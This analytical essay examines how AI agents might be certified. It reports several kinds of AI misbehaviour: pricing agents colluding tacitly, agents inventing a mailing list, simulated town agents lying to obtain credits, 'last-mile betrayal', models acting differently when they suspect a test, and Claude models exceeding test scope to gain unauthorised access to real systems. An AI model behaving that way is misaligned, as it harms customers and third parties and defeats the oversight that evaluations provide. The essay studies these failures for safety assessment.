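A shared limit is much harder to set when the agents belong to different owners. Suppose 300 hotel groups use similar agents, and a linen supplier cuts its price. All the agents might switch to that supplier on the same morning. If the supplier then raised its price because of the sudden demand, they might all move to the next cheapest. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of cycle among shopping agents and compare it with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which algorithmic trading contributed to a temporary loss of about $1 trillion in the value of US shares. Every hotel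 group's certificate would remain accurate throughout. Sellers' certificates would also remain accurate if their pricing agents settled on high prices without exchanging a message.

Only the marketplace could limit all the agents at once. It could delay transactions, or pause trading automatically when too many agents do the same thing, and an examiner could certify these limits. Reid and colleagues, discussing automatic limits on shared resources, advise keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. A public certificate could then confirm that a pause exists without revealing when it would start. On the open internet, there may be no marketplace operator to impose such limits.

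### Whether to withhold certificates

Because limits leave so much out, some people conclude that agents with a broad range of tasks and long running times should get no certificate yet. Nannini and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently satisfy the AI Act. Reid and colleagues report that many companies' risk assessors already follow a similar rule, refusing to authorise an agent when nobody can list its activities in advance.

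There is a good case for refusing to issue a certificate. A buyer who sees the badge but not the line about what the examiner did not assess would get a more accurate impression if there were no certificate.

But refusing to certify an agent doesn't stop people from using it. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can approve broad agents such as OpenClaw without going through a risk department. An agent with a certified spending cap is safer than the same agent with no cap, and buyers need some way to tell them apart.

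The agents that risk departments do approve usually have narrow jobs, such as extracting details from submitted documents, or answering customers from a handbook and declining when the handbook has no answer. Such work can be valuable in large volumes, but companies go without a general digital worker that could take on whatever needs doing. How much they lose is uncertain, because Reid and colleagues found it unclear what customer-facing uses highly autonomous agents have.

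A certificate of limits partly gets around the refusal because it requires a list of only the ways an agent can affect the outside world, not everything it might do. Nannini and colleagues consider a full inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people to be the provider's basic task. That inventory is short for the purchasing agent, but it has no obvious end for an agent that can browse the web and run any code it writes. Withholding a certificate from such an agent seems right unless its operator isolates it well enough to make the list finite.

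### Approving plans or building a record

Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to assess agents whose activities nobody can list in advance. One is to approve each plan the agent makes instead of the agent itself. The purchasing agent might propose asking four suppliers for quotes on 300 sheets and ordering from the cheapest that can deliver by Friday. An assessor can judge that plan in the ordinary way because it contains only a few actions. The gate could then treat the approved plan as a temporary set of limits and block any action outside it.

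This would make the agent slower and less flexible. Agents are useful partly because they change their plans when something goes wrong, and every change would need approval. If an agent submitted 30 plans a day and each took ten minutes to review, reviewing them would take five hours a day, and the reviewer might soon stop reading carefully. A company could reduce the work by approving longer stretches of activity at once. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that sets how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. A new agent might run for an hour between checkpoints, and a dependable one might run for a day.

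The other suggestion is to treat the agent like an apprentice, who earns more responsibility by doing good work. The hotel group could start with a £100 limit, have a manager review every order, and raise the limit after several hundred good ones. A certificate could then record the stage the agent had reached. This suits long-running agents because people can learn about them while they work.

However, an agent's good record on £100 orders may be weak evidence of how it will handle £2,000 contracts. Reid and colleagues describe a bargaining strategy called "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then breaks it when the stakes are highest. A model update could also replace the agent overnight with one that didn't earn the record, so at least part of the apprenticeship would have to be repeated after each major update.

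An apprentice also has a job and a reputation to lose. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI or hold it accountable in the same way. A named manager would therefore have to remain responsible for the agent's mistakes, however good its record became.

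## Whether safe agents make a safe group

An examiner could apply any of the four views to one agent at a time or to a whole group. Testing agents one at a time is much cheaper, and a vendor can arrange it without anyone else's help. It would be enough if agents that were safe individually were always safe together.

Many groups are safe, so the answer isn't simply no. A more exact question is under what conditions a group meets the requirements set for it, if each agent meets its own requirements when tested alone.

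### Two conditions

Suppose an examiner has tested each agent *i* on a range of inputs, *A*ᵢ, and found that it meets its requirement, *G*ᵢ, throughout that range. The group has a requirement of its own, *G*. The group will meet *G* if both of these conditions hold:

- Everything that can reach an agent, including other agents' messages and files, falls within the range the examiner tested.
- The agents' separate requirements, *G*₁ to *G*ₙ, together guarantee *G*.

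The condition on inputs can be met if each agent's requirement includes sending the others only inputs on which the examiner tested them. If all the inputs are in range at the start, no agent can be the first to break its requirement, because until one does, every agent is still working within its tested range. The condition is therefore not circular, even though agent 1 behaves well only if agent 2 sends it sensible inputs, and vice versa.

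Engineers can make this condition achievable by restricting how agents communicate. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, and the contractor gets an executive's business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the booking agent would find two fields empty and ask for the missing details.

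A form also leaves the examiner fewer cases to check. Five fields can be filled or blank in only 32 combinations, whereas nobody can list every way to describe a trip in a paragraph. This matters because about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, according to a study that Reid and colleagues cite.

In some narrow systems, we can infer that a group is safe because each of its agents is safe. We can't infer this if either condition fails, and an examiner who sees only one agent can't check either condition.

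### A permitted update in a hospital

Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery. System B advises on anaesthetic doses and suggests more caution for patients with a high risk score. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, using tighter thresholds for patients A rated high-risk. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on C's output.

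A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent set of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so A probably needs no new assessment. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors validated them for, and C may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

For example, suppose the old version of A gave an 82-year-old a risk of 30%, and the new version gives a more accurate 18%. If C uses looser thresholds below 20%, the alarm for this patient will now sound later. C's vendor may have chosen those thresholds because they worked well with the old scores, including their errors.

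A form wouldn't prevent this, because a score of 18% was always a valid input and would pass a format check. The kind of patient who gets that score has changed. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem between companies whose agents share a form but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". An examiner therefore has to check the meaning of the inputs as well as their format.

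It is also unclear who should deal with the problem. Schnurr finds it hard to say where the substantial modification is, or how the vendors and the hospital should divide responsibility. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, components that combine to influence one high-risk decision count as a single system. But Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this doesn't cover risks between separately controlled agents when no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose. The AI Act requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others after release, but gives them no mechanism for sharing what they find. C's vendor could therefore notice late alarms without learning that A had changed.

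The hospital is in the best position to catch this. Before accepting the update, it could run last year's patient records through the new A and feed the scores to B and C. Schnurr's case is hypothetical, but it needs no unusual technology. The chain can fail even if none of the four systems plans, negotiates or keeps notes.

### The contact list that never existed

Agents that keep notes can produce bad inputs for each other even when none of them has been updated. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written.

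According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet then created an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, says o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist.

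An examiner who tested o3 alone could have found that it invents things. Sonnet's mistake would have looked trivial in a separate test, because an empty file is harmless by itself. But among the four agents, the file served as evidence for the list. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors are hard to undo. Within a session, agents can check a doubtful claim against their logs, but after several rounds of summaries only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it.

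Each agent lost about eight hours, and 23 people still came to the event. The models are also old, and newer ones may invent less. But the case still shows that mixing models from different developers, which companies sometimes hope will prevent shared mistakes, isn't enough, because this group already included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labelling each shared file with its author and source would probably have helped more.

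### When the requirements don't add up

A group can fail even if every input is in range, because the separate requirements may not guarantee the result people want. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance for a paid online service. Each agent sensibly uses the service whenever it helps with its own task, but together they exhaust the allowance long before it resets. They also cite simulations of fisheries and pastures in which language-model agents with neutral instructions usually used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

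A shared quota enforced outside the agents solves this problem when one operator controls the resource. The problem is harder to fix when no single agent can violate the group's requirement on its own, as with a requirement that prices stay competitive.

#### Pricing agents that collude

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them £6, and have 100 customers a day between them. At £10 a kettle, they split the customers and each makes a profit of £200 a day. If one shop cuts its price to £9, it gets all 100 customers and makes £300 that day. The next day the other shop matches the cut, and each makes £150 a day from then on. Compared with staying at £10, the shop that cut its price first gains £100 on the first day and loses £50 every day after, so by the fourth day it is worse off.

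Cutting the price is even less attractive when software reprices every hour, because the rival matches the cut within the hour and the gain shrinks from £100 to about £4. Two agents told only to maximise profit can each infer this from the other's prices and keep prices high without exchanging a message.

The best evidence from a real market comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. In a study by Assad and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted the software, which had no explicit way to communicate. Language-model agents have also converged on prices above the competitive level in simulations. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed simple signals of the kind that hidden collusion would need. Simulated markets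 are simpler than real ones, so these experiments show that such agents can collude, but not how often they do.

An examiner who tests one pricing agent against a fixed list of competitors' prices will see nothing wrong, because the agent doesn't contact its rivals and obeys a rule against agreeing prices with them. The examiner would learn more by testing the agent against a copy of itself. If the two copies settle well above the competitive price, the examiner has found the problem without another company's agent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists collusion as a tendency for developers to evaluate, but Nugteren notes that such evaluations test models individually.

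Vendors have little reason to ask for a test for collusion. Most failures in a group of agents hurt at least one of the companies involved, but collusion raises all their profits at their customers' expense. A marketplace or regulator would have to require the test.

#### Agents that fail together

Companies also use groups to catch mistakes, for example by having three agents review each decision and taking a majority vote. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, the majority will miss only 2.8%. But if all three miss the same errors, the majority will miss 10%, the same as a single reviewer.

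Testing reviewers separately can measure the 10% failure rate but not how often they fail on the same cases. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An examiner should therefore test the reviewers on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

In a more dramatic example from Nugteren, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when researchers combined them, against less than 3% when either worked alone. Nugteren goes too far in attributing the failure solely to interaction. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, the original paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, is about deliberate misuse. It is good evidence that safe models don't stop someone trying to cause harm, but weaker evidence about groups whose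 owners want them to behave safely.

### Five simulated towns

The natural response is to test the group instead of its members. Akkil and colleagues come closest to doing this over a long period. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and changed only the models. Four towns used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

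The agents had to earn credits to buy energy, and died if their energy ran out. They could propose new laws, which passed if 70% voted in favour. The table shows how differently the towns turned out. It gives "forbidden acts", which are mainly punches, thefts and arson, as a share of all actions.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Votes | Forbidden acts | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
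| Claude | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | A moderate number, with real disagreement | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | A few proposals, mostly approved | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | More than any other town, closely divided | 1.4% | 12 |

The Grok town was empty within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents would have scored highly under a standard that only listed forbidden acts, because they hurt almost nobody, but they failed to keep themselves alive.

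The Claude town's 18 confirmed deceptions were mostly appeals for money. An agent would say it had no credits and was about to shut down when the town's ledger showed it still had some. The number overstates how often this happened, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 deceptions originally flagged came from about six episodes. They excluded 11 of the 29, leaving 18, because those 11 belonged to experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

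The comparison that matters most for certification is between the same model in different company.

| Model | Forbidden acts in its own town | Forbidden acts in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that how well an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it. They call changes in behaviour caused by other agents "normative drift", and argue that a model certified in isolation may behave unsafely among other vendors' models.

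### How much the towns can support

The claim that Claude agents behaved worse in groups with other models rests on three of 8,168 acts. One agent, Kade, committed all three on the tenth day, after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home and the town library twice. Kade threatened the arsonist and then stole from it twice. The threat isn't on the paper's list of forbidden acts, which covers punches, thefts and arson.

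Kade had a clean record over 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, but there would have been about a one in four chance of this even if its underlying rate of offences had been the same as in the mixed town. The other nine Claude agents had clean records too, but the all-Claude town had no arsonist to provoke them. The condition on inputs applies here again, and an examiner could have tested it with one agent and a scripted fire.

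The Grok agents changed much more. The three in the mixed town committed 10 forbidden acts, compared with about 105 if they had kept to the rate in the Grok town. But the acts in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation, which began within hours when one agent punched another and the other punched back. A town that avoided the first few punches might have stayed fairly calm. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a peaceful majority restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town, which is possible, though elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority".

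If the Grok result holds up, certifiers who tested Grok agents only with each other would have expected much worse behavior than the agents showed in the mixed town. Testing agents in a different group from the one they will work in can therefore lead certifiers to reject agents that would have been safe, as well as approve agents that won't be.

Another limit of the study is that its figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but the exact numbers varied. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. They work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that long simulations are informative. They have released their prompts and logs, so others can check their work.

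Those prompts make the towns' violation rates a poor guide to what these models would do in a workplace. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, while adding that violence was criminal. One role came with the advice "Take what you can". Few employers would give an agent such instructions. The differences between towns are still informative, because every town had the same instructions.

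The experiment also gives limited support to the argument about certification because Akkil and colleagues never tested an agent alone. They compared groups whose agents all used the same model with a mixed group, so they couldn't measure how well testing each agent separately would have predicted the behavior of either kind of group. Their results support only the rule that a finding about an agent in one group shouldn't appear on a certificate for another group without new evidence. They don't establish that mixed groups are more dangerous, or that testing agents separately is useless.

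### Five line-ups out of a million

Ten agents can form 45 pairs and, counting those pairs, 1,013 groups of two or more (2¹⁰ subsets minus the 11 with fewer than two members). If each agent could run on any of four models, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible line-ups, of which Akkil and colleagues tried five. Testing every line-up for 15 days, one after another, would take about 43,000 years.

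The number falls to 286 if all that matters is how many of the ten agents run on each of the four models, and an examiner with enough money could run those mixes side by side. But the mixed town suggests that it also matters which agent runs on which model. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 forbidden acts, while the third committed only three, even though its role was to stir up conflict.

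Software testers face the same problem with combinations of settings, and often handle it by testing every pair of settings. For agents, a few dozen well-chosen line-ups can include every pairing of models in every pair of positions. This is a sensible way to find failures caused by two agents interacting, but it would probably miss the collapse of the Grok town, which may have required many similar agents in one place.

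A certifier has to choose which groups of agents to test, and can justify that choice only by knowing which groups will exist. A claims department with three fixed agents has one group to test, however many others are possible. The difficulty of certifying groups depends much less on the number of possible groups than on how much control someone has over which agents actually work together.

### Who can test the whole group

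Akkil and colleagues recommend testing models in the configurations in which they will operate, using "representative population mixtures". Whether anyone can do this depends on which of the three governance settings the agents work in.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, so it can test them together in an isolated copy of its systems while an examiner watches. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents that can do little, and adding more as the results allow. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults by removing an agent, delaying its replies, corrupting its output or having two tools contradict each other. The examiner then checks whether the rest of the group contains the fault or spreads it.

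This costs more than testing agents separately, and a failure is harder to repair because the owner must first find out which agent caused it. Nugteren cites a study by Zhang and others in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were still unsure about many cases. An examiner can refuse a certificate without knowing which agent was at fault.

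Under federated governance, no member can test the whole group, but the body that sets the shared rules could require all members to send their agents to a joint test. An online marketplace, for instance, could run its sellers' pricing agents together in a simulated market before letting a new one trade. It knows how much each seller sells, so it can make the simulated mix of agents resemble the real one. It would need to repeat the test when a large seller changes its model.

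Without a joint test, a company can build stand-ins for the other members' agents or use copies of its own. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test, since the results depend on guesses about how other companies built their agents. Nugteren accepts that providers can't test against every possible partner, and proposes that they test behaviour under competitive pressure and conflicting instructions, and alongside systems with different goals. A certificate could truthfully report such tests if it described the partners as simulated.

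In open environments, nobody can test a representative mixture of agents, because nobody knows what the mixture is. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A sample of those accounts might mostly contain copies belonging to a few owners. The population could also be quite different a month later.

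An examiner can still test a single agent by attacking it with the worst messages testers can devise, as Reid and colleagues recommend where no common authority exists. They cite experiments in which one persuasive, hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points, so the attacks should include sustained argument as well as hidden instructions. Passing is evidence that the agent can cope with hostile agents, but it reveals much less about how well-behaved agents will act as a group, such as whether they will all switch supplier on the same morning.

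Nugteren also wants providers to state when they haven't tested a system with other agents. Certifiers could adopt this immediately, in all three settings, by adding one line to the certificate. A buyer who planned to connect the agent to others would then know that the examiner had never tested it that way.

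## Whether a short test predicts weeks of operation

An examiner who has assembled the right group of agents still has to decide how long to watch it. Most evaluations of agents take minutes or hours, as Akkil and colleagues point out, while owners may want to run their agents for months. A short test is good at finding mistakes that an agent makes often, but much worse at finding rare ones or ones that an agent makes only after weeks of storing notes.

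### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, such as sending an email or changing a record. It will get through a 100-step test without a mistake about 90% of the time. It will get through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. In general, if each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* steps is

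1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This treats every mistake as final, which underrates agents that check their work. If the agent repairs nine mistakes out of ten before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and it gets through 1,000 steps 90% of the time. So an examiner should count only the mistakes an agent leaves uncorrected.

The examiner has to estimate the failure rate. If an agent runs for *n* hours without failing, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3/*n* times an hour. (An agent that failed at a rate of 3/*n* would have about a 5% chance of running *n* hours without failing.) The table applies this to an agent whose owner wants to run it for six weeks, or about 1,000 hours.

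| Hours without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a failure in six weeks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 8 hours | Nearly certain |
| 168 (one week) | 1 in 56 hours | Nearly certain |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 hours | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 hours | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10% |

The last column gives the worst case, and the agent may be far more reliable. But a week without failures gives an examiner almost no grounds for promising six weeks without them. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, or nearly three and a half years for one agent.

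Testers can accumulate hours quickly by running many copies of an agent at once. Forty-two agents running around the clock supply about 30,000 hours in a month, but the test contains no evidence about the second month because none of them has run that long. Similarly, watching 42 new cars for a month would reveal far more about faulty brakes than about rust.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that failures are independent of each other, and that the system doesn't change.

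An agent with memory may not fail at a constant rate. It may fail more often as mistaken notes pile up, or less often as it learns the job. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) says in a footnote that if the rate varies, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission and put the system into a random state typical of that point before each test. An examiner who wanted the failure rate in week five would therefore need agents with about five weeks of realistic notes, and then a great many hours of testing at that stage.

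Updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, when a vendor swaps the model or repairs the system, the examiner has zero hours of evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix. In practice, some of the old evidence usually still applies, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much.

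Failures are often not independent either, even when memory and updates play no part. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within their limits on data, tools, scope and time. The "drift" in the title happens within a task, so it isn't the lasting change in behaviour that worries certifiers. Each task ran four times. When an agent overstepped in at least one run of a task, it overstepped in about 83–86% of that task's runs on average, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

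When failures cluster by task, repeated runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose an examiner runs 250 tasks four times each and sees no failures. Treated as 1,000 independent runs, the result puts the failure rate below 0.3%. If repeats of a task always gave the same result, the examiner would have only 250 pieces of evidence, and the bound would be 1.2%. Likewise, 42 copies of an agent doing similar work provide less evidence than 42 independent agents. The examiner should spend the money on more kinds of task instead of more repeats. Clustering also helps testers, because once they find a task that causes failures, the failures are usually easy to reproduce.

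### What aviation and nuclear engineers already knew

Researchers were already discussing the limits of testing safety-critical software more than 30 years ago. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where a flight computer might need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one computer to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 computers.

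Repairing the faults found in a short test doesn't show that a system will run reliably for weeks, because the common faults appear first and the rarer ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the expected time, so each improvement took more testing than the last. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. If a vendor had a million copies of an agent in use, one such fault would cause an error about 200 times a year.

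Littlewood and Strigini also derive a rule of thumb that is easy to apply to agents. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

An agent that has run without failure for any length of time has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. After three days without failure, for example, it has a 50% chance of lasting three more days and about a 7% chance of lasting six more weeks.

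Examiners have opinions before they start testing, since they may know that the vendor's last four agents worked well or that the design is simple. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but show that a claim of very high reliability would depend mostly on it. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has even odds of running a million more hours without failure, an examiner must already believe something close to that before the test. They add that nobody can measure how similar a new software product is to an old one, which makes the vendor's good record hard to use. This problem seems even worse for agents, since two versions of one model can behave very differently.

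Testing can still provide useful evidence about office agents, which don't need the reliability of a flight computer. One uncorrected failure in 10,000 hours would be acceptable for many jobs, and a company running 42 copies can gather enough evidence to check for that rate in a month, though the evidence covers only the first month of operation. Littlewood and Strigini objected when later writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

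The 2011 article also notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can recognise a failure. For a flight computer, the correct output is usually well defined. For an agent that negotiates with suppliers or ranks job applicants, somebody has to judge whether each of those 30,000 hours was free of failures, and this may cost more than running the agents.

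### How little research covers change over time

Only 14 of the 262 papers on testing agents in the survey by Mirto and colleagues are mainly about whether results stay valid over time. Seven of these are among the 53 papers published before 2025, and the other seven are among the 209 published since. Research on testing agents has grown a lot, but almost none of the growth has gone into this problem.

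The exact count is uncertain. One person chose which papers to include, and a second reviewer who classified the same 262 papers put only ten in the category. The count falls to six without the papers that came only from IEEE Xplore, an engineering database. But research on change over time is the smallest category, or tied for smallest, in every count.

Mirto and colleagues call the underlying problem, that an agent can keep changing after its tests are over, a "temporal mismatch". It leads to evidence decay, where a finding was right when the examiner made it and no longer holds. They describe three routes:

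- The agent's memory fills with stale assumptions, or the documents it looks up get worse.
- A tool changes how it works, perhaps without any announcement.
- The workload or the surroundings change.

The paper's example is an agent that plans rehabilitation for patients and becomes less reliable after the clinic changes how it codes therapy appointments. The agent itself has not changed, and it might still pass every test it passed before release, because those tests use the old codes.

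Mirto and colleagues recommend stating in advance which changes would invalidate the evidence. They also warn that even recent evidence can be invalid. For example, a test from last Tuesday is useless if the appointment codes changed on Wednesday. A year-old test may still be fine if nothing relevant has changed since.

### Agents observed for days

Some researchers have now run agents for much longer than a normal test. Smallville, the best known of the early simulated societies, covered at most seven simulated days, and Project Sid, a later one in the game Minecraft, ran for four hours. Akkil and colleagues ran their five towns for 15 real days. The towns had visibly diverged within the first week, which gives some hope of predicting long runs from shorter ones, though a one-day test would have missed most of the divergence.

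*Springdrift* (2026) describes a single agent with a permanent memory that its developer deployed for 23 days and that operated for 19 of them. The agent carried work over between sessions and communication channels, and it diagnosed some of its own faults. Its logs let people reconstruct why it had made a decision. These are good reasons to want agents with long memories, but one agent operating for 19 days is weak evidence of reliability. Even 19 full days without a failure would be compatible with a failure about every 150 hours. *Springdrift* calls for comparisons across several agents and operators.

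*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. It checks whether a model that has been coding with a programmer for many hours still writes like the helpful assistant its developer trained. It found that models from ten organisations drifted from that style. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted how far it drifted, and the size of the effect depended on which model did the judging. In plain chat without tools, the drifted models wrote longer answers and broke rules about output format. Broken formats could cause problems for a group of agents that rely on them to understand each other.

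The study also found that a long history can help models make better tool calls when they continue the same task, because they still have the details of the task available. An agent's failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily rise over time, and a test on a fresh agent might make it look less reliable than it will be after a week.

*ContextEcho* warrants caution for two reasons. Its main comparison uses one representative session, with two others as a check, although the full collection has 57 sessions from 29 people. It also measures style, and a model that has become wordy and informal after eight hours may still be safe with a company's database.

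### A drift index built on simulation

In *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), agents' success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6% once they have drifted, and the first detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. If real agents behaved like this, most certificates for long-running groups would be worthless within weeks.

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including how similar an agent's answers stay, which tools it chooses, how often agents agree and how often people have to step in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting if its index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

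This is a reasonable design for a monitoring tool, but all 847 workflows behind the numbers are simulated. The simulation covers periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two older Claude models. Rath is open about this and describes the results as projections. They show what would happen if agents drifted in the way the simulation assumes, but a certifier needs to know whether real agents do drift that way.

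The results would be hard to interpret even if they came from real agents. Drifting agents needed about three times as many human interventions, for example, but the rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index, so agents with low scores were bound to look worse on it. Rath also describes one group of measures as falling fastest and another as holding up best, but over 500 interactions the first fell 46% and the second 45%.

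This weakens an argument from EU law. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's study to support their conclusion that agents with untraceable drift can't currently comply with the AI Act. The legal reasoning may still be right, but the study is not evidence of how common such drift is among deployed agents.

The experiments suggest that agents probably change over long runs, sometimes for the better, but the size of the change is very uncertain. None of them measured the same agent's failure rate in both its first week and its eighth, which is the information an examiner would most want.

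### Agents that suspect a test

All the arithmetic also depends on the agent behaving in the test as it will at work. Littlewood and Strigini say any prediction requires test cases that are statistically representative of real use. Unlike a conventional program, an AI model can often guess from the setting whether it is being tested, even when the test input is identical to a real one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. A model can consider this without changing what it does. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for cases where the model's behavior did change, using tools that examine its internal workings. These tools linked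 awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, and that effect matters more to a certifier than the percentages do, because a model that suspects a test but behaves as normal is not a problem.

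Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it thinks its work is real, and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and never during real work, the examiner will measure a rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the true one. Testing for longer will only make the wrong figure more precise, and the calculation based on 30,000 clean hours will understate the failure rate while appearing to justify high confidence.

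Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for many commercial certificates. AISI's 96% comes from alignment tests, which may be easier to recognise than a test in which a customer asks for a refund. The size of the problem depends on the difference between how often the agent suspects a test during the examination and how often it does at work, so an agent that always suspected one would behave consistently in both.

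### Agents that mistook real systems for a simulation

Agents can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against misuse that protect the released versions. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

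AISI's own testing in July 2026 produced a separate case, this time with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI case in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Results for models from other developers were similar but less prominent. AISI (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection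 to the test.

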